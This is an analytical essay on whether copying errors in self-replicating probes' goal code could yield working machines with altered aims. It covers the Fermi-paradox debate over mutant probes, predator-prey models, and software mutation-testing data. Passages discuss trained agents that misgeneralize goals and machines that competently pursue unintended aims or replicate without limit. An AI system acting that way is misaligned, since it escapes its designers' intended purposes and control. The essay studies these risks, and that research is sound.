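# Whether random errors in goal code can produce working machines with changed values

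## What has to be true for an error to change a machine's values

A self-replicating machine builds copies of itself and gives each copy the stored instructions it needs to do the same. Engineers have proposed such machines for building up industry on the Moon and for exploring the galaxy. A probe would fly to another star, make more probes from local material and send them on to other stars. With so much copying, the machine's checks may eventually miss an error. If that error is in the part of the instructions that sets the machine's aims, the copy might behave exactly as its original did, or it might break down. It might also work as well as before while pursuing something its designers never intended, a possibility that has fed a long-running fear of runaway probes.

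A random change in the gears of a complicated machine, or in much software, will probably break it. This is less clear for a change in the part that specifies the machine's goal, since a machine can run well on instructions its builder would hate.

### Goal code and competence code

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which grew out of lectures he gave in 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann divided a self-copying machine into four parts. Part A builds any machine for which it has a description. Part B copies descriptions. Part C switches A and B on in the right order and releases the finished copy. Part D can be any other device. The machine carries a description of all four parts, which A uses to build the next machine. If a random change to one element of that description affects A, B or C, the next generation is sterile. If it affects D, the new machine still copies itself,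 but it and its descendants carry a modified device, D′. Von Neumann concluded that a random mutation is most probably lethal but may be survivable and inheritable.

A machine's stored information can be divided in a similar way into goal code, which determines what the machine tries to bring about, and competence code, which determines how well it can act, including how it copies itself. A, B and C are mostly competence code. A machine whose aims were wholly in D would be the worrying case, because an error there could change its aims without affecting the copying machinery. But the two divisions match only loosely. D would also hold some competence, such as the drill and the engine, and the copying machinery contains settings that look a lot like aims. The book's editor, Arthur Burks, noted that in the basic scheme B copies the description twice, and the cycle ends with only one machine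 that still has a description to work from. If B copies it three times, the cycle ends with two such machines, so the number of copies determines whether the population grows.

Designers can put aims in at least three places. The simplest is an explicit objective or parameter that the designer writes down and the rest of the program uses. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the reward function is often simple and hand-written (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). Other examples would be a list of forbidden targets or a cap on offspring.

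Aims can also be encoded in the trained weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts until the network behaves as wanted. *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) describes a lunar replicator controlled by such networks, with weights that designers fix in advance. The demonstration so far is a two-neuron circuit that steers a small desktop robot around obstacles, though no instruction in the circuit states that aim.

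In larger networks, the goal encoded in the weights can differ from the written objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. The reward depended only on the coin, but the agents had learned something closer to "go right". Even that description is too simple, because the part of the network that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different substitutes for the coin. After training, a copying error in the weights of such a machine might have an effect, but one in its reward file would not.

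Finally, an aim can be spread through a whole program, so that no single component specifies it. For example, a probe that mines asteroids may leave other probes alone only because of how its foraging routine interacts with its routine for recognising its own kind. Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, suggest that if designers couple those two routines, one mutation might affect both and produce a predator that feeds only on the line of probes it came from. They advise keeping the two systems independent.

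An observer cannot always find a clear boundary between goal code and competence code. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that turns a reward function into behaviour, p(R). They prove that behaviour alone cannot reveal the pair, because any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. For example, reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). An engineer who has the blueprint knows more than someone who sees only the behaviour. But if an error reverses only the planner, for instance by making it pick the lowest-scoring action instead of the highest, the machine behaves exactly as if its goal had flipped. A programmer would classify the faulty line as planning code, but for estimating risk it belongs with the goal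 code, because changing it changes what the machine brings about.

### What an error can do

An uncorrected error in goal code may have no effect, perhaps because it falls in an option that the program never reads or because the new value leads to all the same choices. Biologists call a change like this a neutral mutation. An error can also make the machine stop or leave it unable to make working copies. It can leave the machine pursuing the same aim less well, like a survey probe that still looks for planets but misses half of them. Finally, it can leave the machine competently pursuing a different aim.

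A mutant has changed goals only if it competently pursues a different aim. A neutral mutant is as safe as the original, and a failed one no longer works. An impaired machine can do damage, but only by accident. Langosco and colleagues make the same comparison for trained agents, noting that incompetence risks accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. Among self-replicating probes, an impaired one will also tend to leave fewer descendants, whereas a changed-goal mutant passes on its new aim as accurately as the original passed on the old one, because the same error-checking now protects the altered code.

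It can be hard to tell an impaired machine from one with a new goal. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) makes this point about trained systems, and adds that in real settings a wrong goal may itself lead to a failure of capability. Some components also affect both competence and goals. For example, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that proposes targets for itself and rejects the unreachable ones. Judging whether a target is reachable draws on the agent's knowledge of its own abilities and also determines which targets it pursues, so an error in that judgement would damage both its competence and its goals.

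Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a usable test: the system must still have the capabilities it would need for the intended goal, and its behaviour must fit some other goal instead. A mutant probe would therefore have to be able to do its old job if someone directed it to. Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal version, which calculates the probability of a record of behaviour, τ, in two ways. The first treats the machine as an agent with an unknown reward function and averages over the candidates: p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), where η(R) is the prior weight on each reward function R. The second treats it as a device following some fixed rule and averages over possible rules. If the behaviour is more probable under the first, and the machine still scores badly on the intended reward, it is pursuing a different goal. They did the full calculation in a small grid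 world. For the video games, they showed only that a plausible alternative goal matched what the agents did.

The CoinRun agents acquired the wrong goal in training, not through random changes to their weights. Their behavior is evidence that a network can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal, but it can't be used to estimate how often a copying error would have this effect.

### The estimate

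The expected number of changed-goal mutants in a programme of copying is

E = N × u × g × v × d

- N is the number of copies.
- u is the chance that a copy carries an uncorrected error.
- g is the chance that the error lies in goal code.
- v is the chance that the copy is still viable, meaning that it can operate and make working copies.
- d is the chance that its aim then differs in a way that matters.

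Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. E is the expected number of new mutants with changed goals, not counting their descendants, which may be far more numerous. If errors are rare and independent, the chance of at least one such mutant is about 1 − e^(−E), or roughly 10% when E is 0.1 and 95% when E is 3.

N can be very large. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) estimates that a galaxy-wide mission would take about 100 billion replications, roughly one for each star. Ellery and Eiben's lunar scheme, in which each machine makes two offspring in each of 13 generations, stops at about two million machines.

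Engineers have considerable control over the error rate, u. Ellery and Eiben call an error rate of one bit in 10⁹ routine for space systems and one in 10¹⁵ desirable. Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI*, argues that error-correcting codes can push the rate as low as anyone likes, and that a line of descent needs to stay accurate for only 23 generations to cross the galaxy. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, adds a cap on the number of generations as a second barrier. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, observes, however, that extra quality control takes time and hardware. On Kowald's account, the accuracy that gives the fastest replication is too low to stop errors from piling up until the probes can no longer reproduce.

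Some invented but not silly numbers show why the remaining factors matter. Take a blueprint of a billion bits and the desirable error rate of one in 10¹⁵. Then u is about one in a million, and 100 billion copies yield about 100,000 faulty ones. If the goal code is a mere thousand bits and errors fall evenly, g is also one in a million, and E comes to 0.1 × v × d. If the aims are spread over a tenth of the blueprint, as they might be in a machine run by trained weights, E comes to 10,000 × v × d. (Errors need not fall evenly. Ellery suggests heavier encoding for critical instructions such as the number of offspring, which would lower g for exactly those bits.)

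The factors v and d describe what an error does once it gets through. People disagree about them, and they are much harder to set by engineering convention than u. The old reply to the fear of runaway probes is that designers could make every mutated copy stillborn, which amounts to claiming that v can be zero.

Both v and d vary between machines, depending on where the aims are stored. If the aims are in a short, explicit parameter, a random error is unlikely to hit them, but one that does leaves everything else intact, so v should be high. If the aims are spread through a program, an error is more likely to hit them, but many such errors will also damage competence or change the aims too slightly to matter.

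### An offspring limit in eight bits

The number of offspring is a good example because the proposed designs include a counter for it. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, gives each machine two counters. One is a physical tail of blank memory cells, which loses a cell before each round of copying and so limits the number of generations. The other controls how many offspring a machine makes per generation, nominally two. Ellery concedes that this second counter makes errors more likely, including uncontrolled replication if it malfunctions, which he likens to cancer.

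Suppose the designers store the offspring limit of two as an ordinary eight-bit number, 00000010. One uncorrected bit flip, which changes a 0 to 1 or a 1 to 0, can turn this byte into any of eight others. The last column of the table shows the population descended from one machine after 13 generations. It uses Ellery's formula, (1 + r)ⁱ, where r is the number of offspring per generation and i is the number of generations, and assumes that every machine breeds up to its limit in every generation.

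| Stored byte | Offspring limit | Machines after 13 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 00000010 (original) | 2 | 1.6 million |
| 00000011 | 3 | 67 million |
| 00000000 | 0 | 1 |
| 00000110 | 6 | 97 billion |
| 00001010 | 10 | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 00010010 | 18 | 4.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| 00100010 | 34 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 01000010 | 66 | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| 10000010 | 130 | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |

One mutant may go on exploring for as long as its parts last, but it makes no copies of itself and so is not viable as a replicator. The other seven may make more copies than their designers intended. For this byte, v is therefore 7/8, so an error in it is not "most probably lethal".

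The value of d is more open to argument. A probe with only enough ore for two offspring will build two even if its limit is higher, and the probes would run out of material before reaching the larger populations in the table. One could also object that a probe with a limit of 3 has the same mission with a slightly looser rule, not a new goal. That objection seems fair for 3 but is much less convincing for 130, where making more probes would displace the machine's other purposes. The value of d is 1 if every increase in the limit counts as a changed goal, and 6/7 if an increase to 3 does not.

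The errors lean towards excess because of how the number is written. Two is near the bottom of a range that runs from 0 to 255, so almost any flip raises it. If the limit were 254, seven of the eight possible flips would lower it. If the designers stored the limit of two in only two bits, as binary 10, a flip could only change it to 3 or 0.

The flip could instead hit a byte that holds an instruction. A processor reads such a byte as the name of an operation, and on many processors some bit patterns name no operation. If the flip produces one of those, the program stops unless the designers have provided a way to recover, and the stopped copy pursues neither its old goal nor a new one. The offspring limit has no such protection, because all 256 patterns are valid numbers, including 130 as well as 2. Experimenters have measured how much of a working program behaves like the number and how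 much like the instruction by editing programs at random and counting how many still work.

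## The dispute over mutated space probes

The scientists who first argued over mutant probes had no such counts. Their dispute began with the question of why, if alien civilisations exist, their machines are not here. Copying errors were raised as a possible reason.

### Why the probes should be here

In 1975 the astrophysicist Michael Hart based an argument on what he called Fact A, that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth. According to Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), an essay on a website about interstellar flight, Hart thought that no law of physics ruled out travel between the stars and that there had been plenty of time for it, so he concluded that no civilisation had colonised the galaxy.

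In *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist* (1980), the physicist Frank Tipler strengthened the case by adding von Neumann's self-copying machines. A civilisation would pay only for the first few probes, enough to make sure that one copied itself in another planetary system. The probes' descendants would fill the galaxy in about 300 million years, a small fraction of its age. One civilisation would have been enough to do this. Since no probe has been found, Tipler concluded that no such civilisation exists.

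Tipler published a short version in a physics magazine in 1981, and replies appeared in Physics Today the following March under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. Most of the letters are about cost and logic, but two are partly about copying errors. The physicist Gregory Benford wrote that the machines would mutate as living things do, because no template copies perfectly and cosmic rays would keep altering them. He wrote that they could malfunction and "change their motivations", compete with their builders for raw materials, or come home deranged and set on destroying the biosphere. A probe that competes with its builders for raw materials may still be following its original instructions exactly, but the deranged one has clearly acquired a new goal. It would also need to have kept the ability to cross interstellar space and carry out an attack.

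The other letter, from Henriette, John and Miroslav Nadj, predicted that some probes would eventually cannibalise others, since a finished probe is a richer and handier source of material than an asteroid. Only a stored rule for recognising their own kind would prevent this. The Nadjs argued from the second law of thermodynamics that no such rule can last forever, because an infallible repair system would need infinite energy. At most, this shows that the error rate is never zero, not that the rule would fail within the number of copies a galactic mission needs.

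Benford thought that a wise society might still launch probes but would keep them within a few hundred parsecs of home (a parsec is about 3.3 light years). The astronomer Carl Sagan and William Newman went further in *The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1983). As Wiley summarises it, they feared a mutation that would both permit and motivate the probes to wipe out the homeworld or to break any limit on their reproduction. In the second case, the probes would turn all the matter in the galaxy into more probes. A prudent civilisation would foresee this and never build one, so the absence of probes would not be evidence that there are no civilisations.

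Much of the later criticism concerns the last step. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, doubts that whole civilisations act with one purpose, and notes that once technology is good enough a few individuals could build a probe illegally. That seems right, and Tipler needs only one exception. But the danger could be real even if some civilisations ignored it. The absence of probes in the solar system does not settle whether the danger is real, because a runaway mutant would be at least as conspicuous as a probe that worked as intended, and nobody knows whether anyone ever launched one.

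### Stillborn copies and clever parents

Wiley reports that Tipler had already conceded in 1980 that probes might mutate, but argued that engineers, unlike evolution, have foresight and can build in restrictions on faulty reproduction. In Wiley's words, these could be so deeply ingrained that any mutant would be a "still-birth". A simple checksum, a short number computed from the blueprint that a copy must match before it starts work, might be enough.

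This proposed design makes v, the chance that an altered copy is viable, zero for every error that the check detects, and leaves v unchanged for errors that it misses. Wiley supports the proposal with the example of computer memory, which stores each bit as a leaky charge that has to be refreshed thousands of times a second, with hardly any undetected errors. That is evidence about u, the chance that a copy carries an uncorrected error, and a good reason to expect few mutants, but it gives no reason to expect those few to be harmless.

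Wiley also accuses Sagan and Newman of "biological bias", the assumption that computers must lack the intelligence of living minds. Wiley argues that an advanced civilisation's probes would be at least as clever as people and would notice if one of their offspring were dangerously abnormal. If we cannot imagine the cancer scenario happening to a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, Wiley says, we should dismiss it for probes too.

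An intelligent parent would be a useful extra check, but intelligence is competence, and a mutant with its parent's intelligence and a different aim would be more dangerous than a stupid one. The test also fits poorly with another part of Wiley's paper. In a model of how colonies spread, Wiley gives each colony a small chance (0.01 per step in one example) of switching between wanting to expand and not wanting to, arguing that it would be absurd to expect a society to keep the same motives forever. Losing interest in colonising is very different from consuming the galaxy, and cultural drift is not a copying error, but the example still shows that intelligence alone does not keep a goal fixed.

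### Probe copies and cell divisions

Wiley's most concrete reply compares probe replication to cell division. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times the 10¹¹ replications of a galactic mission, and many people never have a malignant tumour. By this reckoning, the whole mission carries about 1/100,000 of one person's lifetime cancer risk, even if engineers do no better than evolution.

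The calculation works only if a probe replication is exactly as risky as a cell division. Wiley assumes this because deliberate engineering should do at least as well as blind evolution. That may be a fair expectation about error correction, but replicating a probe involves far more than dividing a cell. A cell copies its DNA and splits, whereas a probe has to mine and refine ore, make and assemble a great many parts, and copy the entire blueprint. One could just as well compare a single replication with the growth of a whole human body. The mission would then be equivalent to 10¹¹ human lifetimes, including all the cancers that occur in them. The comparison gives no reason to prefer either unit, and the choice changes the answer by a factor of 10¹⁶.

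A tumour and a mutant probe also have different surroundings. A tumour grows among tissues that have defences against it, and it normally dies with the body it grew in, whereas a mutant probe could leave for another star.

Even if we accept that the risks are equal, we learn little from the comparison about what an error does. Suppose, to be generous to Sagan and Newman, that every person develops one cancer. The risk per division is then 10⁻¹⁶, and 10¹¹ replications at that risk give an expected number of runaway mutants, E, of 10⁻⁵. But the figure for cells is the product of the probabilities of everything that has to go wrong, which for a probe is u × g × v × d. It could be low because cells repair their DNA well, because damaged cells destroy themselves, or because most mutations do nothing. A machine need not have the same combination of probabilities. In the invented blueprint, where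 u and g are each about one in a million, v × d would have to be one in 10,000 to bring E down to 10⁻⁵. For an error in the eight-bit offspring limit, v × d is at least three in four.

### Brittleness

Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, relies mainly on error correction but also claims that mutation is most likely to yield "abject failure due to brittleness rather than enhanced performance". If so, v would be close to zero even without a checksum.

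Ellery gives no data or reference for this claim. It is plausible for much of a probe, because the parts in a blueprint have to fit together and a bearing of the wrong diameter will not turn. Von Neumann also expected most mutations to be lethal. But v in the estimate is the chance of survival when the error is in goal code, and an average over the whole blueprint is a poor guide to v because most of the blueprint specifies bearings and similar parts.

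The sentence also wrongly treats improvement as the alternative to failure. A random error rarely makes a machine better at its job, but a mutant with a changed goal only needs to be about as good at its new job as it was at the old one.

Ellery also argues that a replicator could multiply out of control only if it could inspect itself, redesign itself and write its own programs. Designers can withhold these abilities, for instance by storing the control system in read-only memory so that it cannot learn. This is a sensible precaution against a machine that rewrites itself, but a probe can still make errors when it copies the memory. Ellery concedes elsewhere that a malfunctioning offspring counter could cause uncontrolled replication, and such a malfunction requires no redesign.

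Ellery disputes the idea that probes would evolve into predators and prey, pointing out that they need only 24 generations to populate the galaxy. With two offspring per probe in each generation, that yields 424 billion probes. The small number of generations is a good reply to anyone who expects slow evolution by many small steps. It is a much weaker reply to the concern that a single error could do all the damage at once, because the chance of such an error depends on the number of copies, not the number of generations. Most of these mutants would appear late and have few or no descendants, since two-thirds of the probes belong to the last generation. But a mutant born in the fourth generation and breeding at the normal rate would have about 3.5 billion descendants by the twenty-fourth.

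The figure of 24 is also based only on the number of probes, not the distance they must travel. Ellery's first flights last 100 years at a tenth of the speed of light, so each covers ten light years, and 24 in succession would reach only 240 light years from home. To cover a galaxy 100,000 light years across in so few generations, later probes would have to make single flights of thousands of light years. If they stopped to copy themselves every ten light years instead, some lines of descent would run to thousands of generations, leaving much more room for gradual change.

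### Predators

Mutated probes could ruin the mission without attacking their makers. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand proposed in 2005 that some probes would mutate into predators, stop exploring and feed on the others, as the Nadjs had predicted. In the extended version of this argument, a food web develops, with probes chasing and eating one another in one part of the galaxy. Tipler's calculation would then fail because the probes would never reach us.

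Wiley answers that the predators could not catch their prey. Ordinary probes spread outwards from the homeworld at top speed and stop only to copy themselves. One probe can hardly catch another travelling between stars at a tenth of the speed of light, so predators would have to attack during those stops. But predators must also stop to copy themselves. A predator that did so less often could overtake the prey, but only in one direction. If it arises east of the homeworld, it will never catch the probes heading west before they reach the galaxy's edge. It can only create a "predator shadow", a region beyond it that ordinary probes never reach.

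Wiley grants that separate predator mutations could completely hem in a civilisation's probes if enough of them arose on all sides. The reply is that other civilisations' probes would cover the gaps and that such mutations should be rare. The second point again relies on the argument from error correction.

The pursuit argument is convincing on its own terms because it holds even if the predators work perfectly. It supports the expectation that probes should have reached us, but it doesn't show that their builders would be safe. Wiley suggests that the predators might be able to expand only back into the territory the probes have already settled, which has the builders' homeworld in the middle.

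Forgan tested the predator idea in a simulation of 500 stars in the galaxy's habitable zone, connected by a network of routes. At each star, the two kinds of probe follow a version of the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. Ordinary probes multiply until they reach a local limit. Predators multiply only by consuming ordinary probes, and die off when there are none to consume.

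When every star has the same conditions, the populations swing up and down with a period of about nine million years and then settle. In Forgan's basic setting, each star can support up to 20,000 ordinary probes. The equations for a single star balance at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators, so predation leaves 5% of the ordinary probes that the star could support. If the prey's growth rate varies from star to star, the total keeps oscillating, but many prey still survive. Forgan concludes that predators cannot explain why we see no probes.

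The simulation does not include mutation. It starts with 1,000 predators and 1,800 ordinary probes at the first star. It shows what could happen once viable predators exist, but has no bearing on how likely they are to arise.

### When the predators can also mine

In Forgan's equations a predator that runs out of prey starves. Chen, Ni and Ong, in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, think this is wrong for machines. A fox cannot live on grass, but a mutant probe could probably still mine an asteroid. Making copies from raw material is a probe's main function, and an error is unlikely to remove that ability at the same moment as it makes other probes look like food. With x for the number of original probes and y for the number of predators, their equations are

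dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

- αx is the rate at which the originals increase by building copies from raw material, after subtracting ordinary breakdowns.
- βxy is the rate at which predators eat originals. It depends on both populations because the more there are of either, the more often they meet.
- Bx is the rate at which originals turn into predators by mutation. The first equation loses what the second gains.
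- δxy is the rate at which predators increase by eating originals.
- γy is the rate at which predators break down.
- Ay is the rate at which predators build more predators from raw material. This is the term that Forgan's equations lack.

Chen and colleagues assume that the originals grow faster than they mutate (α > B) and that predators can build replacements from raw material faster than they break down (A > γ). Because of the second assumption, no term is negative when the predator equation is rearranged as dy/dt = (A − γ)y + δxy + Bx, so the predators keep increasing however few originals remain.

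The equation for the originals can be written as dx/dt = x(α − B − βy). The bracket turns negative once y exceeds (α − B)/β, and stays negative because y never stops rising. From then on the originals decline faster and faster towards extinction. In the older model, a shortage of prey starves the predators and gives the prey a chance to recover, but here it only slows the predators' growth.

The mutants can win without being good miners. In the worked example (α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, δ = 0.1, A = 0.95, B = 0.01), the originals grow at a rate of 0.99 when left alone and the predators at only 0.75. The predators still win because they eat the originals, which do not eat them. The originals die out even without repeated mutation, when B is set to zero and predators arise only once.

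These equations leave out distance, so they treat every predator as able to meet every original anywhere in the galaxy. If Wiley is right about pursuit, the originals would disappear from the regions the predators can reach, while others would stay ahead of them at the frontier. The argument for replacement is much stronger within a single planetary system, where the probes could meet. Either way, probes of some kind fill the galaxy, so Chen and colleagues agree with Forgan that mutation does not explain the absence of probes.

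The model also explains their advice to keep foraging independent of self-recognition. A natural alternative is to link them with a "kill" code that stops any new copy from foraging once it has drifted too far from the originals to count as their own kind. With such a code, one error could upset both systems and leave a probe that no longer uses raw material but still eats its relatives, so that A = 0. The two populations then return to something like the old cycles, or settle down if the predators break down often enough, and the exponential spread through the galaxy stops. If the systems are independent, a mutant predator will probably still be able to mine, and the spread continues.

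This is good advice only for builders who want as many probes as possible and don't mind which kind. Chen and colleagues describe the predators' exponential growth as the behaviour one wants from self-replicating probes. Builders who cared what the probes were for would disagree, because with independent systems the mutant line replaces the original one and takes over the galaxy. A predator that can live only on the originals is also bad, but it limits its own numbers when it destroys them.

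### Probes that only wear down

Kowald, in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, describes errors in cutting, welding, weighing and soldering, which could not produce a working probe with changed values. A probe that makes slightly inaccurate parts gives its successor slightly worse tools, and the successor makes even worse parts. Kowald takes the idea from work on ribosomes, the structures that make a cell's proteins. Ribosomes are partly protein, so they help to build their own replacements. If their accuracy is below a critical level, each generation is worse than the last until production collapses. Above that level, where living cells normally stay, the error rate stabilizes.

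The model for probes is very simple. A probe's functional status after n generations is

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the share of function that each generation passes on. Kowald sets q at 0.95, a loss of 5% per generation, and assumes that replication stops when S falls to 0.1. That happens after 45 generations, since 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1.

The probes slow down long before then, because replication time is proportional to 1/(S − 0.1). With stars five light years apart and probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The expansion never gets past 225 light years. Without the loss of function, it would cover that distance in 45,000 years.

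Kowald stresses that this can happen without a single bit changing in the probe's computers. The last probe in the line has the same goal code as the first but can no longer carry it out. In the estimate's terms, copies gradually stop being viable, but none acquires a different goal.

Kowald calls this a toy model, and the collapse follows from the assumption that q is below 1. At q = 0.99 it comes later, after about 230 generations. The model also treats all probes in a generation as equally worn. In a real population, some probes would be better made than others, and these would replicate faster and perhaps keep the lineage from dying out. Kowald expects a low q because builders who live for a few thousand years at most gain little from a probe that reaches a distant star long after their deaths, so they have no reason to pay for near-perfect accuracy.

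Ellery again relies on error-correcting codes, but these protect stored data, and Kowald's errors are in the physical parts. Precise gauges and stricter inspection would be a better answer, though Kowald considers the extra time and equipment a drawback. Ellery's small number of generations, 24, would leave S at 0.29, well above the point of collapse. But the probes in Kowald's model stop to replicate at every star, so 24 generations take them only 120 light years.

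### The missing value of v

Almost everyone in this dispute assumes some value of v, usually without stating it. Tipler would make it zero by design, and Ellery thinks it is already close to zero. Sagan and Newman's argument requires it to be high enough to frighten a whole civilisation. Forgan avoids the question by starting with working predators.

Chen and colleagues come closest to representing the missing quantity in a model. Their parameter B is the rate at which original probes turn into working predators, so it combines the chance of an error with the chance that the altered probe survives and hunts. They set it at 0.01 because mutation should be much slower than the other processes in the model. They don't specify the unit of time, so nobody could compare that figure with a measured rate even if one existed. B affects how soon the first predator appears, but the replacement of the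 originals does not depend on it.

These guesses have shaped later research. Wiley complains that two detailed models of galactic exploration, one by Bjørk and one by Cotta and Morales, leave out self-replicating probes and cite Sagan and Newman, and Chyba and Hand, as the main reasons. Wiley thinks the exclusion is premature, but the replies on mutation address the error rate and the speed of pursuit, and don't measure v either.

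Jones (2017), in *Practical Von Neumann Machines and the Fermi Paradox*, says that scholars generally ignore the technical problems of designing, building and operating such machines. One of those problems is how a working blueprint responds to random damage, and the software part of it can be studied before anyone builds a probe.

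## Random edits to ordinary and evolved programs

A sorting program or a web server has a job, though it has no aims in any rich sense. Its programmers usually write tests for part of that job, each of which runs the program on some input and checks the result. When someone edits the program at random and runs the tests again, it may pass them all, crash, or run normally but give wrong results. A program that now does a different job would most likely be in the last group, but it could also pass if the tests never exercise the behaviour that changed.

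### Planting faults on purpose

Software engineers have made edits like these for decades, mainly to judge their tests. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with a small fault such as a minus sign in place of a plus. It then runs the tests on every mutant. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the percentage of mutants that the tests kill. According to *Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025), engineers typically take a score above 80% as a sign of good tests.

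Mutation testing spread slowly outside universities, but Google and Meta have reported using it on their own code. *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing* (2024) describes a recent trend towards using language models to write the mutants. Those mutants probably resemble plausible human mistakes more than copying errors, so studies that edit programs by fixed rules are more useful here.

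The word "killed" is misleading here. If the tests expect numbers sorted from smallest to largest, a mutant that sorts them from largest to smallest will fail nearly every test, but it still works as a machine. A mutation score counts it together with mutants that crash at once. To estimate v, the chance that an altered copy is viable, we need to separate mutants that work from those that don't.

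Some surviving mutants are equivalent mutants, which compute exactly what the original computes, so no test can detect them. *Learning from Mutants* (2026) notes that no general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent. Other survivors behave differently, but in ways that the tests don't check or that nobody minds.

### How many edits are neutral

In *Software mutational robustness* (2013), Schulte, Fry and colleagues defined mutational robustness as the fraction of a program's random mutants that compile and pass all the tests. They measured it for 22 programs: four short sorting programs, four programs from a collection used in research on testing, and fourteen pieces of production software, including the text-search tool grep and the web server lighttpd. Together the programs had over 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests.

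Each mutant differed from its original by one random edit, which copied a piece of code to another place, deleted a piece or swapped two pieces. Schulte and colleagues made these edits at two levels. In the source code, which people write, a piece was a statement with everything nested inside it. In the assembly code, which lists the processor's instructions, a piece was a single instruction. For each program, they made at least 200 distinct mutants per kind of edit at each level, or at least 1,200 in total.

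On average, 36.8% of the mutants passed every test. The averages for source code (33.9%) and assembly code (39.6%) were similar. The lowest pass rate for any program was 21.2%, and the highest was 90.4%, for the assembly code of an image library called tiff.

One might suspect that these figures mostly reflect poor tests. Schulte and colleagues took several precautions against this. They edited only code that the tests actually run, since an edit anywhere else would pass automatically. They also compiled each source mutant with an optimising compiler, which strips out dead code, and counted mutants with the same compiled result only once. They then compared programs with very different tests:

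| Programs | Share of statements the tests run | Average share of mutants passing |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting programs | 100% | 26.7% |
| Programs from the testing collection | Close to 100% | 29.8% |
| Production programs | About 38% | 43.7% |

Weak tests probably inflate the figure for production software. The score of 90.4% for tiff comes from ten tests that run only 15% of its statements, so I think it is weak evidence. But more than a quarter of the mutants still passed in the two groups with thorough tests. A further experiment, on sorting programs in several languages, produced a score below the previous low of 21.2%. The average was 27.9%, but a quicksort written in OCaml scored only 11.4%.

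Schulte and colleagues also examined by hand 35 neutral mutants of bubble sort, a simple sorting method, and found that all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed an internal variable in a way that made no difference, and six did extra or redundant work. Three had an equivalent or redundant condition, two ended with a different form of return, one had a change in code that never runs, and one had lost an optimisation. At most six could be equivalent mutants in the strict sense. The other 29 ran differently from the original but did the same job.

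*Software Entropy* (2026) takes a less favourable view of such robustness. It describes the mutants that pass a set of tests as a network joined by single edits, and if most small edits keep a program inside the network, it treats this as a sign that the tests are too permissive. For bubble sort, the manual review supports Schulte and colleagues, since the surviving mutants do sort. Nobody did a similar review for the large programs, where both explanations may be partly right.

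Neutral edits can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues started with an insertion sort in assembly code and made 100 neutral mutants. They edited those again, kept the ones that still passed the tests, and repeated this for 250 rounds. The final programs were 250 edits away from the original and still passed every test. Further edits were also less likely to break them, even when the experimenters kept the programs from growing longer. The code of a line of replicators could similarly change a great deal while its tested behaviour stayed the same, provided that something kept removing the copies that failed.

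A mutant that passes a program's tests can still behave differently from the original. Schulte and colleagues planted five bugs in each of 11 programs, made 5,000 neutral mutants of each program, and then ran held-back tests for the bugs. In eight of the programs, random mutation had fixed a bug in at least one mutant. Renzullo, Forrest and Moses (2017), in *Neutral Networks Enable Distributed Search in Evolution*, found the same in look, a small dictionary program. Among 200 mutants that kept all its working functions, several clusters no longer had a known defect. GenProg, a system that evolves patches for faulty programs, put this to practical use. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, credit it with showing that a computer could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

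The experimenters welcomed those changes because they were looking for repairs. For a probe, the same results mean that a mutant could pass inspection and still behave differently in a situation the inspectors never tried. The share of neutral mutants is therefore only an upper limit on the share of harmless ones, unless the tests cover everything that matters.

### Programs that run but do not sort

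The paper's most useful number for the question of changed goals comes from a side experiment. To see how far weak tests could raise the score, Schulte and colleagues checked only whether mutants of bubble sort compiled and ran without crashing, ignoring their output. Under this test, 84.8% of the mutants passed, compared with 27.3% of the source mutants and 25.7% of the assembly mutants under the full test.

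About 58% of the mutants therefore ran without crashing but did not sort correctly. Only about 15% crashed or failed to compile. The subtraction is rough because the paper does not specify whether the 84.8% refers to source or assembly edits. If v means only being able to run, it is about 0.85 for this program, far from the "abject failure" that Ellery expects of most mutations.

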